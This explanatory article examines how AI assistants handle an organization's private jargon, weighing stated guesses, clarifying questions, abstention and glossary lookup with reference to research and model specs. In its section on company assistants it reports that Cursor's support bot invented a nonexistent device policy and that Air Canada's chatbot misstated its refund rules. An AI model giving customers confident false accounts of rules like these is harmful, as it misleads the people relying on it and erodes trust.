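# How AI assistants should handle an organization's private jargon

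## What private jargon is and why a model cannot know it

Private jargon is the vocabulary an organization creates for itself: project codenames, internal acronyms, and ordinary words that its staff use in their own sense. New employees learn it from colleagues and internal documents, and outsiders rarely encounter it. It matters for AI assistants, the chat and search tools that run on large language models, because people ask them work questions in the words they would use with a colleague, but those models learned mostly from public text. A private term is a word, acronym or codename to which one organization has given a meaning that does not appear in public text. Its local definition is the passage in the organization's own documents that establishes that meaning.

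Suppose an employee of a freight company asks its assistant, "Which forms do I need before a KLR review?" At this invented company KLR stands for "key lane renewal", the yearly renegotiation of prices on the busiest routes. Nothing in the model's training covered it. The assistant could respond in several ways:

- It could invent a meaning and answer with confidence: a KLR review is a "key liability and risk" review, and the employee needs the risk register and the insurance certificate.
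- It could give a stated guess, which names the assumed meaning so that the employee can correct it: "I am taking KLR to mean key liability and risk. If so, you need the risk register."
- It could ask what KLR stands for.
- It could search the company's documents for KLR and answer from what turns up.
- It could abstain, which means declining to answer, ideally with a note of what is missing and who could supply it. Whoever scheduled the review probably knows.

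The confident invention and the stated guess contain the same wrong meaning, but labeling it as a guess lets the employee catch the mistake at a glance. Without that label, the employee may not discover it until the review.

### Rare facts and private facts

A language model acquires its knowledge in pretraining. Training software runs a very large body of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the text better. A later stage, post-training, shapes how the model behaves in conversation. The model's trained-in knowledge is whatever it can state after training without being given a document.

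Some of that knowledge extends beyond the training text because language has patterns. For example, a model that has learned how plurals work can form one it has never seen. Other facts follow no pattern. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses birthdays as its example of these arbitrary facts. Nothing else about a person predicts the date, so a model that has not seen it must choose between one right answer and 364 wrong ones. The paper also derives a lower bound on the resulting errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. (The exact bound subtracts some terms, which are small when the training set is large, there are many plausible wrong answers and the model is well calibrated.) The reasoning is based on an estimator of Alan Turing's, which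 uses the share of facts that appear only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample missed.

Codenames and internal acronyms are arbitrary in the same way as birthdays. But a little-known birthday is a rare public fact, and more training can help with those. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics, some with millions of published works and some with fewer than 50, and checked the references against catalogs. For the 16 models in their main analysis, the quality of recall followed this formula:

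quality = σ(α·log₁₀P + β·log₁₀S + γ)

Here P is the number of parameters, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a stand-in for how often the topic occurs in training text. The constants α, β and γ are estimated from the data, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1. Model size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation. Recall improves with a larger model or more text about the topic.

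Models also store more than they readily produce. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to test whether models could supply a fact when given the passage leading up to it and, separately, whether they could answer ordinary questions about it. The first test indicated that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but the models failed to recall 25–33% of them when answering without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not produce directly.

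None of this helps with KLR. The model has no stored meaning to recover, so longer reasoning can only refine a guess. In Smith and colleagues' formula, recall goes to zero as S approaches zero, whatever the size of the model, because the logarithm of S falls without limit. This extrapolates beyond the data, which covered only topics with some literature, but it is hard to see how the result could be different. Even a hundred times more public text might not contain what one freight company means by KLR.

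### Retrieval, calibration and abstention

If the meaning of a private term is written down anywhere, it is in the organization's own documents. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a document collection and gives the model the passages it finds before the model answers, without changing the model's parameters. In *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) call RAG the standard way to ground a model in information that its training lacked. For their test, they generated the files of a fictional company and deliberately included codenames and acronyms that mean nothing outside it but that a search needs to find the right file.

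Finding a file that uses a term is easier than finding one that explains it. *Guess Me if You Can*, a 2018 Microsoft Research paper by Li, Zhao and colleagues, sampled 1,000 documents from a Microsoft question-and-answer forum and found that only 7% of the acronyms appeared in the same document as their meaning. The sample comes from one forum at one company, and a formal handbook would presumably define more of its acronyms, but the result suggests why a search for KLR might return a dozen messages about KLR reviews and no definition.

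An assistant in that position has to judge whether it has enough information. That judgment depends on calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues give the usual example of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. They argue that pretraining alone pushes models toward calibration and that post-training can undo some of it.

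Even a perfectly calibrated model can be overconfident about private terms, because calibration is measured across a whole set of questions. If one work question in ten depends on a private term, a model could state 90% confidence every time, get every private question wrong and all the others right, and still be perfectly calibrated. The employee needs the model to state lower confidence on the KLR question specifically.

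Low confidence is also a standard ground for abstention. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, lists two others: the question may be unanswerable, or the question or the reply may conflict with human values. The KLR question doesn't fit this scheme neatly, because any colleague could answer it but the model cannot from its training alone. Abstention can also make an assistant less useful. Kalai and colleagues note that a program could avoid hallucination (plausible but false output) entirely by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and replying "I don't know" to everything else. Few people would want such an assistant. Needless abstention is declining a question that the model could have answered correctly from its knowledge or the supplied passages, and any remedy for invented meanings risks producing more of it.

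### Three kinds of private term

How likely an assistant is to go wrong depends partly on what the term looks like.

Some private terms, such as KLR, are opaque codes. *X-SYNTH* (2026) gives another example, "FZ", which stands for "Formal Zone" on one sales platform. Nobody could work that out from the letters, but an outsider who sees FZ at least knows that they are missing something.

Other jargon terms are public acronyms with a private expansion. Li and colleagues give the example of "AI", which in some Microsoft documents meant "Asset Intelligence". An outsider would assume the public meaning and be wrong, although the surrounding words may help. For example, "SP" has several meanings at Microsoft, but a following "2" points to "Service Pack" and a following "2003" to "SharePoint". A private meaning can also become a rare public one. "Asset Intelligence" was a meaning found mainly inside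 Microsoft, and Li and colleagues made it public by printing it in a conference paper.

Redefined words are private terms that look like ordinary language. *Corporate Language Model (CLM)* (2026), a proposal for company-specific AI systems, gives the example of "qualified opportunity", a phrase that any salesperson understands but each firm defines by its own rules. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) describe a real distribution agreement that defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in its Exhibit A. A separate clause requires the distributor to report unauthorized use of the Trademarks. Under the usual meaning of the word, the distributor would have to report a confusingly similar name that is not on the list, but under the contract's definition it does not.

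A reader who sees only the reporting clause has no reason to suspect a special definition, because the sentence is grammatical and the word is common and makes sense in its usual meaning. Wu and Xiao trace this to writers leaving out what they expect their readers to know already. The person who drafted the reporting clause expected a reader who had been through the definitions. A contract lawyer might take the capital T as a hint that a definition exists somewhere, but could not work out the definition from it, and workplace chat has no such convention. More public text would not help with a redefined word either and, if anything, would strengthen the usual meaning.

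### Knowing a meaning and knowing that one is missing

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) offers some evidence, from the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, on why familiar words might not make a model cautious. By default, the model declined to answer. When a question concerned something it knew well, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" signal switched the default off and the model answered. For an unknown name, Michael Batkin, the default stayed on. The signal could also misfire. If the model recognized a name but knew nothing else about the person, it sometimes made up an answer.

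*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) finds a similar gap between familiarity and knowledge in a family of Polish models. An internal signal separated famous athletes from obscure ones almost perfectly. Yet under the strictest marking, the smallest model answered correctly for none of 42 familiar names, and the largest for 19. Both studies concern people's names. If common words work similarly, "Trademarks" would count as familiar, and the model would go ahead and answer.

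An assistant needs to know what a term means, whether from training or from a supplied passage, and to recognize when it doesn't know. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) shows that a model can recognize that a term doesn't exist when asked directly, yet still define it when asked what it means. The study tested models on more than 60,000 plausible but nonexistent terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry", made by recombining pieces of real ones and discarding any that appeared in a huge text collection. When asked whether an invented technical term existed, Gemini 2.5 Pro said it did 3% of the time. When asked what such a term meant, it supplied a meaning 35% of the time. The second question assumes that the term has a meaning, as does nearly every question an employee would ask about KLR.

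The parallel with private jargon is imperfect because private terms are real. An assistant would be wrong to say "There is no such term" about KLR, which has an upcoming review. Jung and Gonen also noticed that web search often helps assistants abstain, probably because a search for a nonexistent term returns nothing. That could help with an opaque code, but a search for "trademarks" would return millions of irrelevant pages.

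### Four ways for an answer to be wrong

Researchers already classify language model errors by the standard they use to judge an answer. Wu and Xiao add a fourth category, the missing local definition, to three established ones. The examples below are all answers to questions about the distribution agreement.

| Error | Standard for judging the answer | Is the needed evidence in front of the model? | Example |
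|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | Facts about the world | Not required | The assistant gives the wrong length for a trademark registration under national law. |
| Unfaithfulness to the supplied text | The supplied text | Yes | The clause requires a report to the manufacturer, and the assistant tells the distributor to report to the police. |
| Conflict between text and memory | The supplied text against trained-in knowledge | Yes, and it contradicts what the model learned | The assistant has the Exhibit A definition in front of it and applies the usual meaning anyway. |
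| Missing local definition | The full source document | No | The assistant sees only the reporting clause and applies the usual meaning. |

The last two rows end in the same wrong answer but need different fixes. If the model has the definition, the fix is to make the model follow it. If the definition is missing, a model that follows its text faithfully still answers wrongly, and a reviewer who checks the answer only against the passages the model saw will miss the error. In Wu and Xiao's tests without definitions, one model erred on 44% of questions about redefined common words and 25% of those about invented words.

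### The positions

There are four main views on what an assistant should do with a term like KLR. The first is that it should make its best guess and state its assumption, since many guesses will be right and the user can correct the rest. The second is that it should ask first. The third, which is stricter, is that an assistant used at work should answer only from the organization's records and abstain when they don't contain the answer. The fourth is that the organization should teach the assistant its vocabulary beforehand, through a glossary or further training, so that the question seldom arises.

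Much of the disagreement depends on facts about models. Guessing openly and asking both work only if the assistant notices that it doesn't know a term, which is plausible for KLR and doubtful for "Trademarks". Relying on the records works only if the model can tell from a failed or partial search when to stay silent. Teaching the vocabulary requires less of the model, but somebody has to know which words to teach and keep the list current. Whichever behavior an organization prefers, it also matters whether developers can train a model to do it without making the model abstain needlessly more often, and whether a test can show that they succeeded.

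## The case for a stated guess and the case for asking first

An assistant that cannot find out what KLR means still has to reply. People who favor a stated guess and people who favor asking first agree that the reply should tell the employee that the assistant doesn't know the term. They disagree about whether the reply should also attempt an answer.

### Answering now and naming the assumption

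The main argument for stating a guess is that it saves the employee time. Nearly every request leaves something out, and an assistant that asked about each omission would be exhausting to use. A correct guess gives the employee the answer at once, and correcting a wrong one takes about as long as answering a question would have. A wrong guess can also be easier to respond to than an open question, because it shows what the assistant has misunderstood.

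OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 version), which describes how the company's models should behave, tells the assistant to weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the inconvenience of a question. Usually the assistant should "take a stab at fulfilling the request" and mention what further information would help. The exceptions are tasks that are too ambiguous or difficult with the information available, and tasks where a wrong assumption could do too much harm, such as making a payment or sending a text message that could reach a user's ex instead of their spouse. Before asking, the assistant should try to find the missing information itself by searching files or the web. For KLR, this means the assistant should search the company's documents first and choose between guessing and asking only if the search fails.

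Two of OpenAI's examples show when it wants an assistant to guess and when it wants it to ask. In one, a user asks for popular colleges in Rochester. The approved reply lists colleges in Rochester, New York, and invites the user to say if they meant a different Rochester. Asking "New York or Minnesota?" is a violation. In the other, a user asks who is on the roster of the Giants, and the approved reply asks whether they mean the San Francisco baseball team, the New York football team or the Yomiuri baseball team in Japan. Giving the San Francisco roster without asking is a violation unless the assistant has context to support it, such as a stored memory that the user is a fan.

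The likely difference is that one Rochester is the clear favorite, while the three teams are closer rivals and the wrong roster is useless. In both examples, though, the candidates the assistant knows include the right one. With KLR, it can invent dozens of expansions but has no reason to think that "key lane renewal" is one of them. A public acronym with a private expansion is riskier. An assistant at Microsoft that read "AI" would strongly favor "artificial intelligence" and probably not think the assumption worth stating. The Rochester example would support going ahead.

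A better parallel for KLR is OpenAI's example of an MD5 hash, a string of 32 characters that a standard procedure computes from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears all over the web, so a model may have memorized it and can give it. For the hash of "gremlin", though, the approved reply is to say that the assistant isn't sure and recommend a dedicated tool. Giving a wrong hash is a violation even with "I believe it's" in front of it, and a worse one without those words. A model that has never seen a particular hash or codename has nothing to reason from, so its guess has almost no chance of being right, and hedging doesn't make such a guess worthwhile.

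OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes of answering under uncertainty, from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

This ranking supports a stated guess over a confident invention, since either may be wrong and a hedged error is less bad. It also places a hedged right answer just below a confident one. But it supports guessing less than "take a stab" does, because it places no answer above any wrong answer. It also doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another, so two companies could both accept it while one wants its assistant to guess at 30% confidence and the other insists on 95%.

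The Model Spec lists private information as a source of uncertainty under "inherent world limitations", next to subjective experiences and historical counterfactuals. KLR fits poorly there because any colleague could explain it, and an assistant that treated the term as unknowable might hedge and stop. OpenAI's example of a hard-to-verify question suggests a more useful response. Asked why one company wants to acquire another, the assistant should pass on what reports suggest and add that neither company has confirmed it. Stating a reason as fact and replying only that it's hard to say are both violations. The equivalent for KLR would be "I found four messages about KLR reviews, all from the pricing team, but none explains the term." This gives the employee a lead without inventing a meaning.

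Some requests, such as moving Thursday's KLR review to Friday, do not depend on what the jargon means. OpenAI advises leaving out uncertain details that a reply doesn't need, which here means writing "KLR" in the invitation without expanding it. In other settings there is nobody to ask, such as when a model sorts support tickets overnight. For output that goes straight into another program, OpenAI tells the model to proceed despite some ambiguity. In one example, the model translates a piece of code and still states its guess, using a code comment to record where it assumes the code will run.

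The advice on guessing and asking is a default. OpenAI classes it as a "guideline", its lowest level of authority, which both users and developers can override. A company that wants its assistant to ask first can therefore instruct it to.

### How the guidance changed in 2026

OpenAI has since revised the document. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the August 18, 2026 version clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both changes matter for private terms, because a question about a KLR review presupposes that the assistant knows what one is, and an assistant that cannot open the company's files should tell the employee so.

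A larger revision followed on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company wants models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The company reorganized the document around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes this value as being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about.

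The revision also added a section on context, which covers earlier conversations, stored memories, files and search results. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that when something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, the model should disclose its assumption or ask. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if a payee's bank details have changed. The model should also distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. If an assistant guesses a meaning for KLR and the employee doesn't object, it should not later treat that guess as the employee's definition.

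*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new texts and judges them similar in philosophy and practice. By this account, the model should cover all the readings of an ambiguous question if it can, and seek clarification as needed. Covering every reading would work for "the Giants" when the name could mean three teams, but not for an acronym with hundreds of possible expansions.

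OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). In OpenAI's compliance tests, later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s overall. Those tests covered every part of the Model Spec that concerns text-only conversations, so a good overall score could hide poor handling of unfamiliar terms.

Anthropic has also moved toward acting first. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) quotes a section that Anthropic added in April 2026 to the system prompt of its Claude chat app, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. The section tells Claude that when a request leaves minor details open, the person usually wants a reasonable attempt now, "not to be interviewed first". Claude should ask at the start only if it cannot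 answer without the missing information, as when a user mentions an attachment that isn't there. If search or another tool could settle the matter, Claude should try that before asking. A related instruction bars Claude from telling users that it lacks access to something, such as their files, until it has checked for a suitable tool.

Whether KLR is a minor detail depends on the request. It is minor if it appears once in a ten-page memo that an employee wants summarized. In "Which forms do I need before a KLR review?" it is more like the missing attachment, because the whole answer depends on it. So Anthropic's rule could favor asking in the second case, even though it generally favors acting.

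Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, states that Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance when it is relevant, and should express neither more nor less confidence than it has. Claude may therefore state a guess, but it must also convey how confident it is. "I am taking KLR to mean key liability and risk" names the assumption, but it sounds as though the assistant had grounds for it. If the assistant has only the three letters to go on, a calibrated reply would add that it has almost no basis for this reading. An employee might then reasonably wonder why the assistant hadn't just asked.

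### Asking first

The simplest argument for asking is that the user often knows what the term means. Someone who asks for help preparing a KLR review has probably been invited to one, and may have sat through several. They can explain the abbreviation in three words, so guessing makes little sense, particularly if the chance of guessing correctly is tiny.

The reply can also help the assistant find pages that its first search missed. The freight company may have a page titled "Forms for key lane renewals" that never uses the acronym KLR, so a search for the acronym misses it. Once the assistant knows the full name, it can search for that and find the page. The employee has to explain the term only once, because the assistant can use the meaning for the rest of the conversation.

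OpenAI gives a similar example in which a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. In the approved reply, the assistant says the label is hard to make out and asks for the name of the medication. Replying "It looks like ibuprofen" or "I can't answer that" is a violation. The user has the bottle and a mistake could be dangerous, so a short question is better than guessing or abstaining.

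*PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) presents a system that chooses among answering, asking and abstaining. In its motivating example, an employee asks a legal assistant, "Am I entitled to redundancy pay?" The assistant finds the correct clause and accurately reports that employees qualify after two years of continuous service. But it never asks how long this employee has worked there, which is only fourteen months, so the employee comes away with a wrong answer.

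A common remedy is to give each answer a confidence score and abstain if the score is too low. Baidya objects that a single score mixes up two situations that call for different replies. Sometimes a fact is missing that the user could supply, and the assistant should ask for it. At other times no clarification would help, and the assistant should abstain. Baidya therefore compares what the assistant has with what the question requires, and defines an incompleteness measure:

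incompleteness = missing details / (known details + missing details)

The assistant answers when no information is missing, asks when the user could plausibly supply what is missing, and abstains when the user could not. Baidya describes the trade-off in terms of expected benefit. A correct answer receives a high reward, and an invented one receives a heavy penalty. Asking takes a turn of conversation but reduces the missing information. Abstaining is safe but gives the user no information.

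To train a model to choose among these actions, Baidya merged four question-answering datasets into about 61,000 examples that list which details are known and which are missing. Baidya also built a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts and entities, from 105,420 text passages. The graph contains placeholders for details a user could supply, and its links are weighted by whether they led to answerable questions. Baidya then fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 9,000 examples drawn from the graph and the datasets. The resulting planner only chooses the action, and separate components write the answer, question or refusal.

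For comparison, Baidya tested three increasingly sophisticated RAG pipelines without this training. They chose the right action only 34–38% of the time, about the same as choosing at random among three equally common options. They usually answered whether or not they had enough information. The study's main score is macro F1, which rewards choosing an action when it is right and not choosing it when it is wrong, and weights the three actions equally.

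| Measure | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 | 26.7% for the basic pipeline, 35.3% for the best | 55.6% |
| Share of the cases calling for abstention in which the system abstained | 13.3% | 58.1% |
| Hallucination rate | 42.7% for the basic pipeline | 33.8% |

The trained planner was clearly better on all three measures, though its hallucination rate of one in three would be unacceptable in most workplaces. One of the more elaborate pipelines, with better search and a step for checking its own work, had a hallucination rate of 51.7%, higher than the basic pipeline's. Baidya attributes this to the better search, which finds more plausible-looking passages that encourage the model to answer.

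Baidya concludes that only training, not pipelines or prompts, can produce this behavior. Three pipelines are weak evidence for such a general claim. Training helped a 7-billion-parameter model, but much larger models may respond better to a plain instruction to ask.

The scheme also has some gaps for private terms. Baidya uses the knowledge graph to decide whether a missing fact is recoverable, and a topic with no entry there counts as irrecoverable. Under this rule, the system should abstain if KLR appears nowhere in the collection, even though the employee may know exactly what it means. Whether a private term is recoverable depends on what the user knows, which the graph doesn't include.

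The incompleteness measure has a different problem. It counts details without weighing them by importance. Suppose an employee gives the assistant nine relevant facts about an upcoming review and uses one undefined acronym. Incompleteness is only 10%, but if the answer depends on the acronym, the assistant will almost certainly answer incorrectly. Baidya proposes that the risk of hallucination rises with incompleteness but does not test this statistically.

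The signs of ambiguity that Baidya lists would also miss KLR. They include very short questions, pronouns that refer to nothing, vague quantities and the absence of any named entity. "Which forms do I need before a KLR review?" has nine words and no stray pronouns, and software might well take KLR for a named entity.

### What guessing, asking and abstaining are worth

A simple scoring scheme helps to show when each choice is best. Let a right answer score 1, a wrong answer −c and abstention 0, and let p be the chance that the assistant's guess is right. The average value of guessing is then:

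p − (1 − p)c

Answering is better than abstaining when p, the probability that the answer is right, is greater than c/(1 + c), where c is the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good (c = 3), the assistant should be more than 75% sure before it answers. If a mistake is nearly harmless (c = 0.2), 17% is enough.

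Let q be the penalty for interrupting the user with a question, and let a be the chance that asking leads to a right answer. If it doesn't, the assistant abstains, so the expected value of asking is a − q. If asking succeeds 90% of the time and the penalty is 0.2, the expected value is 0.7.

A guess that is 60% likely to be right is worth −0.6 when c is 3, so the assistant should ask. A guess that is 90% likely to be right is worth 0.88 when c is 0.2, so the assistant should answer. Guessing is worth more than 0.7 only if the assistant is at least 92.5% sure when c is 3, or 75% sure when c is 0.2. These thresholds are well above the ones for abstaining. If the assistant is 50% sure and a mistake would do little harm, guessing is better than staying silent, but asking is better still.

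The assistant also needs some idea of p, and it is far from clear that a model can estimate this for a private term.

So far the scheme treats all guesses alike, which understates the advantage of stating a guess. Naming the assumption reduces the harm from a mistake, but only if the user can spot the error. An employee who knows what KLR means sees "key liability and risk", corrects it and gets the right answer one turn later. A colleague who has never heard of KLR has no reason to doubt the expansion and takes the risk register to the review.

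The knowledge that lets a user correct a wrong guess is the same knowledge that lets them answer a question. Let k be the chance that the user knows the term. Asking is then worth k − q. Suppose that a user who knows the term always catches a wrong guess, and that correcting it costs the same as answering a question. A stated guess is then worth:

p + (1 − p)[k(1 − q) − (1 − k)c]

The part in square brackets is the average result of a wrong guess. The user either catches it and gets a right answer after one interruption, or misses it and suffers the full harm. The table uses c = 3 and q = 0.2, and assumes that users never catch an unlabeled wrong guess.

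| Chance that the guess is right | Chance that the user knows the term | Unlabeled guess | Stated guess | Asking | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | −0.60 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 10% | 90% | −2.60 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 60% | 10% | −0.60 | −0.45 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 10% | 10% | −2.60 | −2.26 | −0.10 | 0 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern explains both positions. If the user probably knows the term, OpenAI's advice to try first works well when the guess is decent, even though an uncaught mistake would do a lot of harm. With these figures, a stated guess is better than asking once it is about 48% likely to be right. A guess at an opaque code such as KLR will usually be much less likely than that to be right, so asking is better. If the user probably doesn't know the term, a stated guess is nearly as harmful as an unlabeled one, and abstaining is best.

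The assumption most favorable to guessing is that knowledgeable users always notice the label. A busy employee may skip it and go straight to the list of forms. If only half of those who know the term notice that the assistant has it wrong, the stated guess in the first row falls from 0.77 to 0.08, while asking stays at 0.70. A question is harder to overlook because the employee gets no answer until they reply. OpenAI's guidance treats a stated assumption as something the user can simply correct, and it seems to give too little weight to the chance that the user will miss it.

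The burden of asking also varies. One question about one acronym is a small interruption, but a memo with ten unfamiliar terms could produce ten. The assistant can reduce the burden by grouping its questions or by asking only about the terms that affect the answer. OpenAI also suggests starting on the task and asking in the meantime, where possible. That suits a request with parts that don't depend on the unknown term, but everything in the KLR question depends on it, so there would be little to start on.

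### When the user does not know either

One objection to asking is that the user may not know the term either. A new employee reading someone else's memo may have come to the assistant because they don't know what KLR is. Asking them wastes time and could embarrass them, especially if they were hoping to avoid admitting it to a colleague. In the scoring scheme, asking is worse than abstaining whenever k is less than q.

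The objection is sound, but it counts even more strongly against the stated guess. The new employee can't answer the question or correct the guess, but after a question they at least know that they have learned nothing. They may believe a plausible guess about what KLR means and repeat it to others.

The wording of a request often suggests whether the user knows what a term means. Someone who writes "Draft an agenda for my KLR review" probably knows what KLR means, so an assistant that paid attention to wording would ask them. If the user asked "What does KLR stand for?", it would search for the meaning instead, and decline to guess if it found nothing. Other requests are ambiguous, such as "Which forms do I need before a KLR review?", which could come from someone who knows the term or someone who doesn't.

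The assistant can also ask a question that a newcomer can answer without knowing the term, such as "Where did you come across KLR?" If the employee saw it in a memo from the pricing team, the assistant can search that team's documents or suggest asking the memo's author. Even if the search finds nothing, the employee now knows whom to ask, which they wouldn't have learned from a bare "I don't know."

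Neither stating a guess nor asking first helps with a redefined word such as "Trademarks" if the assistant doesn't notice that the word may have a special meaning. Telling it to list its assumptions every time would not help much, because almost any word in a contract could have a special definition and nobody would read the list. For these words, the assistant needs to see the definition before it answers.

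## The case for answering only from the organization's records

People who favor relying on records want a workplace assistant to look up private terms, answer from what it finds, and abstain if it finds nothing. A quoted definition is useful even to someone who doesn't know the term, while stated guesses and clarifying questions work best for users who already do. A new employee who has never heard of KLR can read "KLR: key lane renewal, the yearly renegotiation of prices on our busiest routes", see which document it comes from, and judge whether it fits.

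Their main argument is that an organization's own usage determines what its jargon means. KLR means "key lane renewal" only because the freight company uses the letters that way. If the user doesn't know the term either, the company's documents are the only evidence available to the assistant, and an answer that ignores them can be right only by luck.

Models also seem to use definitions well once they have them. When Wu and Xiao supplied the source definition for a set of synthetic questions, the accuracy of one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, rose from 70% to 97%. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) recommends defining important terms explicitly even when a whole profession uses them. Software engineers already do this for each other by putting glossaries in the documents that specify what a program must do.

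### Two company assistants that misstated policy

Two well-known incidents show what can happen when a company's assistant departs from the company's rules. Both concern policies, not jargon, but a company chooses its refund rules much as it chooses its codenames, so a plausible answer about either may still be wrong.

The first is the subject of the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling from British Columbia. In November 2022, on the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, customers who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. In fact, the airline did not accept bereavement requests after the trip, as stated on another page of the site that the chatbot's reply linked to.

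Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for $794.98 and $845.38, and applied for the discount within a week. After months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link. The airline argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. It ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

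Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, so the ruling doesn't establish whether a language model composed the reply or a person scripted it. Either way, the link in the reply shows that an assistant can cite the right page and still contradict it. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another.

The second incident involved Cursor, an AI coding tool whose AI support bot, "Sam", told customers about a login policy that did not exist. In April 2025 some users were logged out whenever they switched devices. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that customers who asked about it received an email from Sam describing the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new login policy. eWeek quotes the email as calling "one device per subscription" a core security feature.

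Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* reproduces The Register's report on what followed. Michael Truell, a cofounder of the company, wrote "We have no such policy" and confirmed that customers could use Cursor on several machines. The real cause appears to have been a bug that created unwanted sessions on slow connections. The company refunded the developer who raised the problem and began labeling AI replies in its email support. By then, according to Goldman, users were saying they had canceled their subscriptions.

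Looking up the rule would have been enough in the Air Canada case, because the correct answer was one click away. In the Cursor case, no such rule existed, and the records probably didn't explain a bug that the company was still investigating. The bot needed to abstain by saying something like "I can't find any policy that limits devices, so I am passing this to an engineer."

Cursor continued to use AI for support. Nolan (2025), in *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*, reports that, according to Truell, the company had automated roughly 80% of its employees' support tickets and had built a system that answers staff questions about the company. The 80% figure measures how much work the company automated, not how often the answers are right.

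### How Golden-Retriever looks terms up

*Golden-Retriever* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system built specifically for workplace jargon, developed by the data storage company Western Digital and two research partners. The paper begins with a failure of ordinary RAG. An engineer asks about the "PUC architecture" of a memory chip, and the system expands PUC as "Process-Unit-Controller" instead of "Peripheral Under Cell". If that error causes the search to return the wrong passages, checking the answer against them comes too late. Golden-Retriever therefore works out what the terms mean before it searches.

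Some of the work happens in advance. Software extracts the text from the company's slides, images and tables and splits it into chunks of about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A language model then summarizes each chunk from the perspective of an expert in the field, and the summaries go into the document collection to make the material easier to find. When somebody asks a question, the system goes through these steps:

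1. **Find the jargon.** A language model lists the abbreviations and specialist terms in the question. An and colleagues chose a model for this because simply matching words against a dictionary would miss typos and terms that the dictionary lacks.
2. **Identify the context.** The model picks the subject of the question from a fixed list. "RAG" could mean retrieval-augmented generation in a question about AI, or "recombination-activating gene" in one about genetics.
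3. **Query the dictionary.** Ordinary code looks up each term and retrieves its full name, a description and any notes. The language model doesn't write the database query, which avoids a source of errors.
4. **Rewrite the question.** The system adds the context and the definitions to the user's original wording.
5. **Search and answer.** The rewritten question goes to a standard RAG system.
6. **Report a miss.** If the dictionary has no entry for a term, the system replies that it cannot answer because information is missing. It names the term and tells the user to check the spelling or ask the manager of the knowledge base to add it.

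If KLR had an entry, the search would include "key lane renewal" and could find the forms page without the employee having to explain the acronym. Even if there were no entry, the employee would at least learn which term caused the problem and who could fix it, and the next person to ask might get an answer.

An and colleagues tested the system on 58 multiple-choice questions from training material for newly hired engineers. They ran each of six quizzes five times with three open models and averaged the scores.

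| Model | Model alone | Plain RAG | Golden-Retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 21.2 (37%) | 27.0 (47%) | 38.0 (66%) |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 23.0 (40%) | 27.0 (47%) | 33.8 (58%) |
| Shisa, a Llama 3 variant | 21.0 (36%) | 22.0 (38%) | 30.6 (53%) |

Golden-Retriever had the highest total score with every model. Plain RAG sometimes lowered scores. On the fourth quiz, Llama 3 averaged 3.6 out of 10 alone, 2.0 with plain RAG and 6.0 with Golden-Retriever. On the second quiz, plain RAG already scored 10 out of 10, so Golden-Retriever could not improve on it.

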